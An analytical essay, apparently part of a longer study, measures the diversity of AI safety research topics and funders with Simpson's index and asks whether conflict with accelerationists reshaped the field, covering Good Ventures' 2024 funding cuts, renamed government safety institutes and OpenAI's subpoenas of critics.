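The best baseline is *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), whose data dates from two months before e/acc began. The researchers downloaded 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website for technical discussion, on 21 March 2022. They added 707 papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. A language model turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers, and an algorithm used these to sort the texts into five clusters. The researchers chose a name for each cluster by looking at who had written most in it, then checked the name against the cluster's most common words.

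| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal concepts for thinking about AI systems and their goals | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment | Finding out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment and learn from rewards | 567 | 18% |
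| AI governance | Politics, economics, military questions and ethics | 383 | 12% |

Simpson's index for these clusters is 0.78, and the maximum for five clusters is 0.80, so the clusters are fairly even in size. That evenness is partly an artefact, because the researchers chose the number of clusters and this kind of algorithm tends to produce clusters of similar size. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that two texts in the same cluster may use different methods or belong to different research agendas.

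The foundations cluster was the largest, with 988 articles, and depended heavily on a few people. Its five most productive writers have 444 authorships between them, compared with 75 for the top five in tool alignment, a cluster of 593 articles. An agenda as concentrated as foundations can shrink a lot because three or four people change jobs, regardless of politics.

Work on foundations, values and governance appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, while work on agents and tools appeared mostly on arXiv. A study that counts only papers will therefore miss much of the theoretical work and make the field look narrower than it is.

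Gaps in the data can also make research output appear to fall. In Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, the number of arXiv papers seemed to drop sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that their collection was incomplete, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's AI section. With the extra papers included, arXiv output had grown as fast as the forum's.

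### From philosophy to experiments

A dataset from July 2026 covers a longer period, listing 323 documented events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. The events involve 129 people, organisations and funders. Each entry records a single fact, such as a founding, a publication or a grant, with a source and a confidence rating. The events are sorted into 18 directions, grouped into four families: foundations and strategy, technical safety, governance and infrastructure, and AI capabilities.

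Foundations and strategy was the largest of the four families in 2005–2013, with 67 percent of events, but fell to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 percent and became the largest. The field did not become less balanced, though someone who valued the older philosophical work could reasonably call the change a loss. Simpson's index, which is higher when events are spread more evenly across the families, was between 0.44 and 0.52 in the first period and between 0.52 and 0.58 in the last, depending on how the remaining third of events divided.

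The 18 directions give a finer measure. The table excludes grants, and the ranges cover the different ways the remaining events could have been divided among the smaller directions.

| Period | Events | Largest directions | Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2012 | 5 | Broad strategy 2 | 0.72 |
| 2022–2023 | 33 | Field-building 12, governance 5, evaluations 4, interpretability 3, control 2 | 0.77–0.81 |
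| 2024–June 2026 | 82 | Governance 26, interpretability 12, evaluations 12, robustness 9, model organisms 6 | 0.80–0.84 |

(Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.)

These figures are weak evidence. Five events are too few for a meaningful index. The number of events also depends on how thorough the search was, and it was far more thorough for recent years than for early ones. Many of the governance events are laws and summits, which governments decide on. Still, if one direction had taken over the field since 2022, it would probably stand out among 82 events, and none does.

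The founding of new organisations supports the same conclusion. The dataset records 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most of any year, and 7 in 2025. Many of the new groups had between one and five staff and a narrow specialism. For example, Goodfire and Transluce work on interpretability, and Palisade Research works on AI security. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build an AI that makes predictions but does not act. The fight over SB 1047 was at its height in 2024, so the conflict evidently did not stop people from starting organisations. However, Simpson's index can't show whether a dozen small interpretability and security groups add many different ideas, because it ignores how similar the categories are.

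An agenda can also disappear from a history like this because it succeeded. The last event for reward modelling, which trains a system on people's judgments of its answers, dates from 2017. But papers on reward modelling and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because AI companies had made the technique a standard part of building chatbots. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, did fade. Its events thin out after 2021, with a single entry in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of mission.

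### What the big conferences accept

The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted 55,794 papers since 2019, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. These made up 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019, 1.0 percent in 2022, 4.2 percent in 2024 and 8.3 percent in 2026.

Of 17 safety topics, interpretability has the most papers (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). These six make up 89 percent of the total. Simpson's diversity index is 0.84, about what six equally popular topics would give. Adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs designed to fool them, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

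Only 27 of the conference papers, or about 1 percent, are on agent foundations. Theorists were already publishing mainly on the forum in 2022, so the gap between this figure and the 31 percent in Kirchner and colleagues' data does not show that theory has collapsed. The conferences also have only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, though safety organisations have done a lot of work on both.

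In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had ties to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text (16 percent) had such ties. The search could miss some ties, so the true share may be higher, but most of the growth has still come from researchers outside the dedicated organisations.

In Coser's theory, the pressure to conform arises inside close-knit groups, and many of these newer authors have no obvious stake in the fight with accelerationists. If the core of the community did narrow, including their papers could easily obscure it. A fair test would calculate the index separately for the core and the newer authors, year by year.

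### Yearly lists of research agendas

Three annual "shallow reviews" list the active agendas in technical safety, including those on the forum. Gavin, who helped compile the 2023 review, wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years. Most of those years came before e/acc existed, so the field's agendas normally changed quickly even without accelerationists.

The 2023 review also estimated that about 70 people worked on sixteen of the theoretical agendas combined, and that twelve of those agendas had five people or fewer each. It estimated that about 63 people worked on a single other agenda, testing models for dangerous abilities. Much of the field's variety therefore depended on tiny groups. Losing these groups would barely change a measure of balance. Weitzman's measure is better at detecting such a loss because it ignores headcounts.

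The next review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), mentioned the conflict directly. It observed that bringing safety ideas into the mainstream had polarised opinion and that "an organised opposition has stood up at last". It also reported that the move into governance was continuing and that researchers were still turning from alignment to control, but it did not attribute either shift to the opposition.

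Readers argued about the turn to control in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. One thought researchers were giving up on teaching AI good values. Another replied that control improves the chance of catching a dangerous system and lets people get useful work from capable models in the meantime. Both explanations are about what is technically possible, and neither involves accelerationists.

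Comparing the three reviews by size would be misleading. According to the 2025 edition's *Methodology* page, the number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, because the compilers searched harder and the field had grown. They also replaced the main categories in 2025 and split or merged many agendas, so an agenda can disappear from the list while people are still working on it.

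The 2025 list can still be measured on its own, because *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the number of outputs, mostly papers and posts, for each agenda. The totals below exclude its separate entries for the AI companies.

| Heading | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and checking behaviour, mostly from outside the model | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
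| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, people and institutions | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Simpson's index is 0.78 across the seven headings and 0.98 across all 74 agendas, equivalent to about 42 agendas of equal size. That is a lot of variety for a field whose critics warn of monoculture. But almost four fifths of the outputs belong to the first three headings, and most of that work studies large language models. The distances between many of these agendas in the Rao-Stirling measure would therefore probably be small. Kirchner and colleagues' method could supply the distances, since it places every text in a common space.

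Effort is also uneven across problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* matches research agendas to a list of core difficulties. In that list, 24 agendas address specifying human values, and only six address corrigibility, the problem of building a capable system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

Theory seems to have lost ground. Its share is 8 percent in the review, whereas foundations alone had 31 percent in the 2022 data, or 35 percent without governance, which the reviews leave out. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Kirchner and colleagues counted every forum post they could download, while the review covers one year and its compilers admit that they mostly catch work that is easy to write up as a paper. The list also has errors; a reader from the company AE Studio complained that the titles of all three outputs under its agenda were invented, apparently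 by a language model. These problems seem unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied collaboration instead of topics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the three above and three that specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a trial on papers of known type, the search had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics, so they used a language model to check whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

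About 45 percent of these matched only safety terms, 46 percent only ethics terms and the rest both. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by combining the scores of all their papers. They linked authors by joint papers rather than citations, which are a noisier sign of contact. They left out authors with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

The study's main finding is that 83.1 percent of links join people on the same side, compared with only about half if people in this network were paired at random. This tendency to work with similar people is called homophily.

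The figure overstates the divide, however. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because if someone who had written only about safety published with someone who had written only about ethics, the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. The 17 percent of links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the analysis apparently placed on one side. The labels also come from the same papers that create the links, so two people who wrote all their papers together automatically get the same label.

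Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network. If each author had two papers drawn at random from the collection, about 59 percent would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459² = 0.59). By this rough comparison, researchers specialise only somewhat more than they would by chance.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a few brokers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of them. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Prolific authors connect almost any two groups in a co-authorship network, so the result mostly reflects how scientists publish. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the figure to 50.8 percent in the real network and 47.5 percent in the shuffled one, so the real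 connections were no more fragile.

The distances between people are also less dramatic than the headline. This table shows the share of pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 percent of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) are connected, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were shuffled, which indicates some separation. Yet an ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the same-side average is no longer statistically significant.

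The keyword lists also count "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms, although governance is one of the AI safety community's main activities. They count "explainability" and "testing" as safety terms, although many people who use them have no interest in catastrophic risk. The safety side of this network is therefore a different population from the community in conflict with accelerationists.

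The study contains no accelerationists. It also pools six years into one network, so it can't show whether safety researchers moved closer to ethics researchers after 2022, as the theory of alliances under threat predicts, or further away. Splitting the same data by year would answer that. The reasons Roytburg and Miller give for the divide don't involve a common enemy. Ethics researchers object to the focus on speculative dangers, and engineers complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into a specification.

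### Which changes came first

Research turned to deep learning and then to large neural networks before the factional conflict began, which suggests that the conflict did not cause these major shifts. The changes from 2023 onwards came during the conflict, but they consist mostly of growth in the number of papers and organisations.

| Time | Change in research | Stage of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
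| After about 2014 | AI research concentrates on deep learning | None |
| 2020–2021 | Safety researchers turn to large neural networks, and agent foundations starts to fade | None |
| 2023 | Yearly safety papers double, and interpretability becomes the largest conference topic | The argument reaches the public |
| 2024 | A record number of safety organisations start | The fight over SB 1047 |
| 2025 | Safety papers increase by another 74 percent | Federal policy turns towards accelerationists |

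Benchmarks, fixed tests that give every system a score, are a well-documented explanation for the first of these shifts. In *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson used interviews, archives and computer analysis to follow AI research from 1956 to 2021. They argue that benchmarks and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, strengthened each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are unusually good at. The networks are also hard to understand, so researchers found it harder to judge each other's work in the traditional way and came to rely on scores. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture" dedicated to scaling up, which they say brought very rapid progress but discouraged people from exploring alternatives.

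*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, lists support vector machines and Bayesian networks among the methods that faded after about 2014. It quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that if only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to a method that already works.

The same incentive probably operates in AI safety, where a team can report how often an attack succeeds or how many faults a method detects. Agent foundations has no such score, which may be why it hardly appears at the conferences. But benchmarks can't be the only cause. If they were, theory should have kept its share of the Alignment Forum, where posts don't need a record score. Its share is still only 8 percent in the 2025 review, which covers the forum.

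Language models explain more of the new research agendas than the influence of accelerationists does. By 2020 many safety researchers had concluded that powerful AI would come from large neural networks, so they began to study the networks that existed. Several of the newest agendas could not have started earlier. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which had 17 outputs in 2025, involves reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so it requires models that write out their reasoning. Research on emergent misalignment, which also had 17, began when researchers found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Both agendas can be explained without accelerationists.

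These records give little support to two predictions about the conflict. If opponents inspire new ideas, some safety agendas should take up accelerationist arguments, but none of the 74 in the 2025 review is built around one. However, the review excludes policy and strategy, where responses to accelerationism would be most likely. If conflict makes researchers avoid their opponents' topics, safety agendas should stay away from the interests of the AI ethics community. But six agendas concern whole groups and institutions, and one of these, on the plurality of human values and cultures, is closer to those interests.

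The other prediction is that policy work converges on the same questions under attack while technical work stays spread out. Governance's share of events did rise, from 15 percent in 2022–2023 to 32 percent in 2024–2026. But those events include the European Union's AI Act and a series of international summits, so the increase doesn't show that researchers gave up other policy questions to fight over American bills. Showing that would require a list of what policy researchers wrote about each year.

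There is also little sign that authors are hiding their work on safety. The number of arXiv papers that use AI safety phrases rose from 427 in 2022 to 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025, even though governments have recently taken "safety" out of institutional names. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Some individuals may still avoid the word, especially in grant applications, which these counts don't include. The health researchers Kempner studied removed sensitive words from their applications after politicians attacked them.

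## Funding records: who pays and what was dropped

AI safety has many more funders than it had when the conflict began, and its funding is less concentrated. But private money for unusual ideas still comes from very few people, and in 2024 the largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, stopped funding some of those ideas. His long public explanation was mostly about his own allies, his limited attention and American party politics, and little in it suggests that accelerationists were a reason.

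### From one donor to several

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, gives his money away with his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches and recommends grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. For years Good Ventures accepted nearly every recommendation, so people in the field treated the two as one funder.

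The July 2026 dataset on the field's history itemises 79 grants worth $763.6 million. About $128 million of that dates from 2014–2019, and most of it came from Open Philanthropy. Three Open Philanthropy grants make up 71 percent of the money for those years: $55 million for a policy centre at Georgetown University, $30 million for OpenAI and $5.6 million for a research centre at Berkeley.

The second large donor was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It made $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return the money.

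Governments supplied much of the growth in funding from 2023. The British AI institute accounts for about $159 million, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, accounts for another $74 million. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union added smaller programmes. Over the whole period, philanthropists provided 54 percent of the itemised funding, governments 44 percent and a fund backed by AI companies 1 percent.

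Investors have also put $268.5 million into five start-ups. The dataset counts this money separately because investors expect a return. Four of the start-ups, which received 81 percent of the money, sell protection against attacks on AI systems. The fifth, Goodfire, works on interpretability. Venture capital therefore gives the field another source of income, but it doesn't fund theoretical work that can't be sold.

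### How concentrated the money is

Write sᵢ for funder i's share of the money. The concentration index is then

Σ sᵢ²

Simpson's index is 1 minus the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. Dividing 1 by that chance gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

| Funder | Itemised grants ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
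| Open Philanthropy | 176.8 | 23.1% | 0.054 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 159.0 | 20.8% | 0.043 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144.0 | 18.9% | 0.036 |
| ARIA | 74.0 | 9.7% | 0.009 |
| Future of Life Institute | 39.0 | 5.1% | 0.003 |
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | 4.8% | 0.002 |
| 14 others | 134.3 | 17.6% | 0.003 |
| Total | 763.6 | 100% | 0.150 |

An index of 0.150 is equivalent to 6.7 equal-sized funders. In 2014–2019, Open Philanthropy's 71 percent share alone would have put the index at 0.50 or higher, so the field had the equivalent of at most two equal-sized funders.

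The answer depends on who counts as a separate funder. Two of the listed bodies belong to the British government and three to the US government. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who is also listed under his own name. Open Philanthropy's annual totals add up to $304.5 million, far more than its itemised grants.

| Way of counting | Index | Equal-sized funders |
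|---|---|---|
| All 20 funders as listed | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| Open Philanthropy at its annual totals | 0.187 | 5.3 |
| Related funders merged | 0.194 | 5.1 |
| Philanthropists only | 0.314 | 3.2 |

By every measure, funding is less concentrated than it was in the 2010s. The last row matters most for heterodox views, because governments fund a fairly narrow range of work. For example, governments provided about $76 million of the $96.7 million that went to evaluations. Someone with an unusual theory about the goals of future AI systems has the equivalent of about three private funders to approach, including Moskovitz.

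### Research paid for inside companies

The biggest gap in this record is research that AI companies fund themselves. The dataset has only $1.04 million of itemised grants for interpretability, although the number of interpretability papers on arXiv rose almost tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Universities and general grants to research groups paid for some of that work, and companies such as Anthropic paid for much of the rest through salaries and computing power. A grants database also may not show when company spending ends. For example, in July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of very advanced systems, and in May 2024 it disbanded the team.

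Adding company money could make the index misleading. Suppose three AI companies had together spent another $763.6 million on safety research, in equal shares. The index would fall from 0.150 to 0.121, the equivalent of 8.3 funders, so funding would look more diverse. But all three companies build large language models and have similar reasons to study them, and the index, like Simpson's, doesn't account for such similarities.

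The government figures have a different weakness, because some are announced budgets rather than money already spent. The largest category, at $326.1 million, is field-building, which includes fellowships, institutes and funds that make smaller grants. Its total doesn't show which research agendas the recipients later chose.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a "handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It would also stop expanding into new causes by default. It said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the cuts did not reflect the value of the work. It said it was making them because so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin.

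Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologised to the affected groups and named research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one area that Good Ventures would not enter. The rest came out through recipients, forum discussions and later statements.

| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures withdrew or declined | Connection to AI safety |
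|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it | Affects how people should treat and bargain with AI systems |
| Wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp | Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support | None |
| Projects of the rationalist movement | Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost support | Hosts much of the field's discussion |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work | Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants confirmed it | Direct |
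| Some research on humanity's long-term future | Good Ventures relaxed its limits in 2025 | Produced many of the field's founding ideas |

If the foundation's own figures are right, its AI safety portfolio lost less than a tenth of its value. But Good Ventures could provide most of the money available to a small agenda. Rethink Priorities found another donor for its insect work through 2026, but for its work on digital minds it raised only some replacement money and no long-term commitments, as one of its supporters reported in November 2024.

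### Why Moskovitz made the cuts

Moskovitz answered questions under Berger's post for days. His main critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, suggested that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to avoid topics that hurt their reputation or were "weird" in a way that caused them other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right and added that these problems harmed the whole effective altruism movement. He said work on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, the "Terminator" story, when a catastrophe could happen in many other ways.

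He later withdrew that agreement because readers had taken it to mean that he cared only about public relations. He wrote that his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also limited, and that he had less of them than money. Every new cause brought decisions to defend and mistakes to answer for. He had hoped other donors would share this burden, and FTX had seemed like the start of that. After FTX collapsed, outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried.

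Moskovitz gave "potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of a risk he accepted because he believed in the work, not as a reason for dropping a cause. He contrasted this with insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without being convinced. Fear of retribution may still have indirectly influenced his decisions to drop causes, since a donor who is already anxious about politics has less patience for other trouble.

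Moskovitz also had moral objections. Rationalists value judging an idea separately from the person who holds it, and he thought this habit made room for people with repugnant views. He did not want to find out again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it did more good than harm on average. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy to judge individual cases for him.

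### Habryka's charges

Habryka thought "reducing the number of priorities" was the wrong description, because Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, yet could no longer get a grant. He called the new policy a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. He argued that researchers can't follow an argument wherever it leads if a funder decides in advance which conclusions are acceptable, and that AI risk is too poorly understood for anyone to know which conclusions are safe to exclude. Moskovitz replied that he had needed "broad strokes" because he had failed to predict which individual proposals would cause trouble later.

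Habryka also said that the cuts would make people afraid to think about socially risky questions. Moskovitz agreed that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He wrote that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely admit to such effects, but Moskovitz was deferring to Habryka's impression of how other people felt and had no evidence of his own. Neither man said how many people had changed their work.

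In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka added that a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation now had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If that is accurate, the effect reaches well beyond any list of dropped areas. A grant officer who can't explain an odd but harmless project to the donor will not propose it, so the grants database will contain no record of a rejection.

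Habryka was not a neutral witness because he had lost funding, and the hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response. Listeners who commented on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* disagreed about whether Habryka had been fair. One objected to explaining the decision by reputation alone, because Moskovitz had also talked about moral responsibility and the strain of answering for work he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture.

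Some of Habryka's evidence also predates the decision. He had tried to build grant programmes that would bring in more donors. About 14 months before the announcement, he asked Open Philanthropy to support them, and it refused. He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the field's dependence on one funder. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged such work, and that he too wanted more funders.

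Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about whether strange ideas attract donors or drive them away. Habryka argued that organisations such as Bostrom's former institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had attracted Tallinn and other wealthy supporters. Moskovitz thought that effective altruism had become less appealing to donors as it took on more fringe projects. Both could be right about different donors, so a movement that drops its strangest work might gain money from some and lose it from others.

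### The dispute over conservative grants

The most serious charge for AI policy was that Open Philanthropy would not fund work "even slightly right of center". Habryka attributed this alleged refusal to Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party. He warned that it would polarise AI policy, because a group that worked with conservatives might lose its largest donor. Another user repeated the claim in November 2024 in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, and the leader of another organisation replied only that it was false.

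Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, gave a fuller answer under his forum name, lukeprog. He confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he said the boundary was fuzzy and the restriction much narrower than Habryka claimed. According to Muehlhauser, Good Ventures still funded fellows and groups who regularly worked with Republicans, and Open Philanthropy sent other conservative proposals to other donors. He said millions of dollars were available, but after years of searching his team had found few projects good enough to fund.

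Habryka replied that other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them and that Good Ventures still provided about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied the figure, especially for his own team. Habryka then gave an example, starting from the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice. A joint fund had raised $20 million a year from other donors, and he credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million. Open Philanthropy would need about three such successes for outside money to reach 5 percent. This calculation covers all causes, including global health, and Habryka conceded that Good Ventures' share could be much lower in AI policy.

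Both men therefore agree that the largest donor turned down some conservative AI policy work, but they disagree about how much. The shortage of good proposals that Muehlhauser described doesn't resolve this, because people who expect the main donor to refuse them may never apply. Other users pointed to Open Philanthropy grants to a libertarian-leaning think tank and a conservative organisation, but those were for work on immigration and criminal justice. They show that it was willing to fund the right in the past, but are little evidence about its AI funding after 2024.

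### Did accelerationists cause the cuts?

The timing is consistent with factional conflict having had some influence. Habryka thinks that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, the period of Andreessen's manifesto and the crisis at OpenAI. But the collapse of FTX only months earlier and the approaching presidential election could also explain the change.

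Accelerationist attacks do not appear to explain Good Ventures' decision to abandon some areas. Accelerationists mainly attacked the claim that AI could cause human extinction and the demand for regulation, but Moskovitz wanted to give AI safety more of his attention. One forum user observed that hardly any of the abandoned areas had received bad press, while the critical articles were mostly about AI risk and FTX, which had little to do with shrimp or insects.

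Criticism from inside his own movement made Moskovitz less open about individual decisions. He had written that explaining them would give critics more "attack surface". When several readers assumed that he meant hostile journalists or politicians, he replied that he meant effective altruists, who disputed every boundary he drew.

Good Ventures then reversed part of the decision while accelerationists were gaining power. On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that it would again consider work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's future. By then Trump had been in office for eight months and Leading the Future had started up. A donor that had withdrawn because of accelerationists in 2024 would have had more reason to stay away in late 2025. Berger didn't think the change was very large, since other donors were already funding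 some of this work.

Party politics is the best explanation for the grants to conservatives. Moskovitz supported Democrats, and once Republicans controlled the federal government, refusing to fund conservatives became a bigger handicap in AI policy. Factional conflict could have contributed to the reversal by giving safety groups a reason to find Republican allies. If so, it widened the range of funded work.

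The decision only partly resembles channelling, the tendency of donors to favour a movement's respectable organisations. Good Ventures moved away from projects that embarrassed it, but the embarrassment came from their subjects and associations. The campaign to stop the race to superhuman AI is not among the areas it is known to have dropped. Muehlhauser, speaking for himself, wrote that people who believe building superhuman AI would kill everyone should be encouraged to say so loudly.

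### Pressure from governments

Governments allied with accelerationists or eager for growth have changed what public bodies call this research. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, rather than bias or free speech. Later that year, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

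The British institute became more concerned with security. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack. It also pays outside researchers to work on alignment, through a programme that accounts for roughly $34 million of the British money in the dataset. The institute's new name signalled a narrower mission, but the narrowing affected work on bias and fairness more than work on catastrophic risk. This widened the distance between publicly funded AI safety and the AI ethics community.

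Wired reported in March 2025 that the agency that housed the US institute had sent its research partners a revised agreement, which no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". This is a clearer case of accelerationist influence than anything Good Ventures did, because officials who wanted faster development controlled the agreement. Wired described the new wording, but nobody has measured whether the partners changed their research or, like many of the health researchers in Kempner's survey, only their vocabulary.

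Officials have since attacked the donors themselves. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, highlighting its interest in animal welfare and its comparisons between the value of different lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 remark in which Amodei compared the badness of an adult's death with that of an infant's. These attacks target the movement's stranger ideas, as Moskovitz might have feared. They came two years after his decision, so they could not have caused it, but they give new donors a reason to be cautious.

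### OpenAI's subpoenas

Non-profits that criticise AI companies also came under legal pressure in 2025. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI's lawyers used the case to demand documents from outside groups. In October NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of the company had received subpoenas. One was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, a California law on transparency at AI companies. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Another was the Midas Project, a watchdog group, whose founder said OpenAI wanted to know whom the group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

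OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account. He wrote that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief that supported Musk's side, so OpenAI had good reason to ask who funded the group and whether it was working with Musk. Encode said it had no funding from Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that the company should avoid becoming a frightening power.

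A company that suspects a rival is behind its critics would normally ask about their funding, but that suspicion doesn't explain as easily why it would ask for correspondence about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, responding to legal demands takes a small organisation time and money, and the demands could make donors and sources nervous. We can't tell how many others decided to keep quiet from the cases of groups that spoke to reporters. Any chilling effect would also fall mainly on people who campaign about corporate conduct, and would hardly affect people who study the internals of models.

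### New donors in 2026

The field may soon have far more money than it has ever had. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth $112 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. If AI safety received 1 percent of the money the founders promised, that would exceed the total of all the itemised grants in the dataset.

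Little of this has reached the field yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The public benefit fund may not add much to safety research. One use Anthropic has suggested for it is helping people whose jobs are affected by AI, and Olson reports that the company's safety and interpretability work will stay in-house.

Most of the money from OpenAI's side has so far gone to causes other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, has three programmes, one of which supports "practical technical solutions" to AI's risks. Its largest recent announcements include more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million shared among 163 local non-profits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The Rockefeller Foundation has also announced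 a separate $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services. The word "practical" suggests that the AI programme will favour tools people can soon use, though its grants could prove otherwise.

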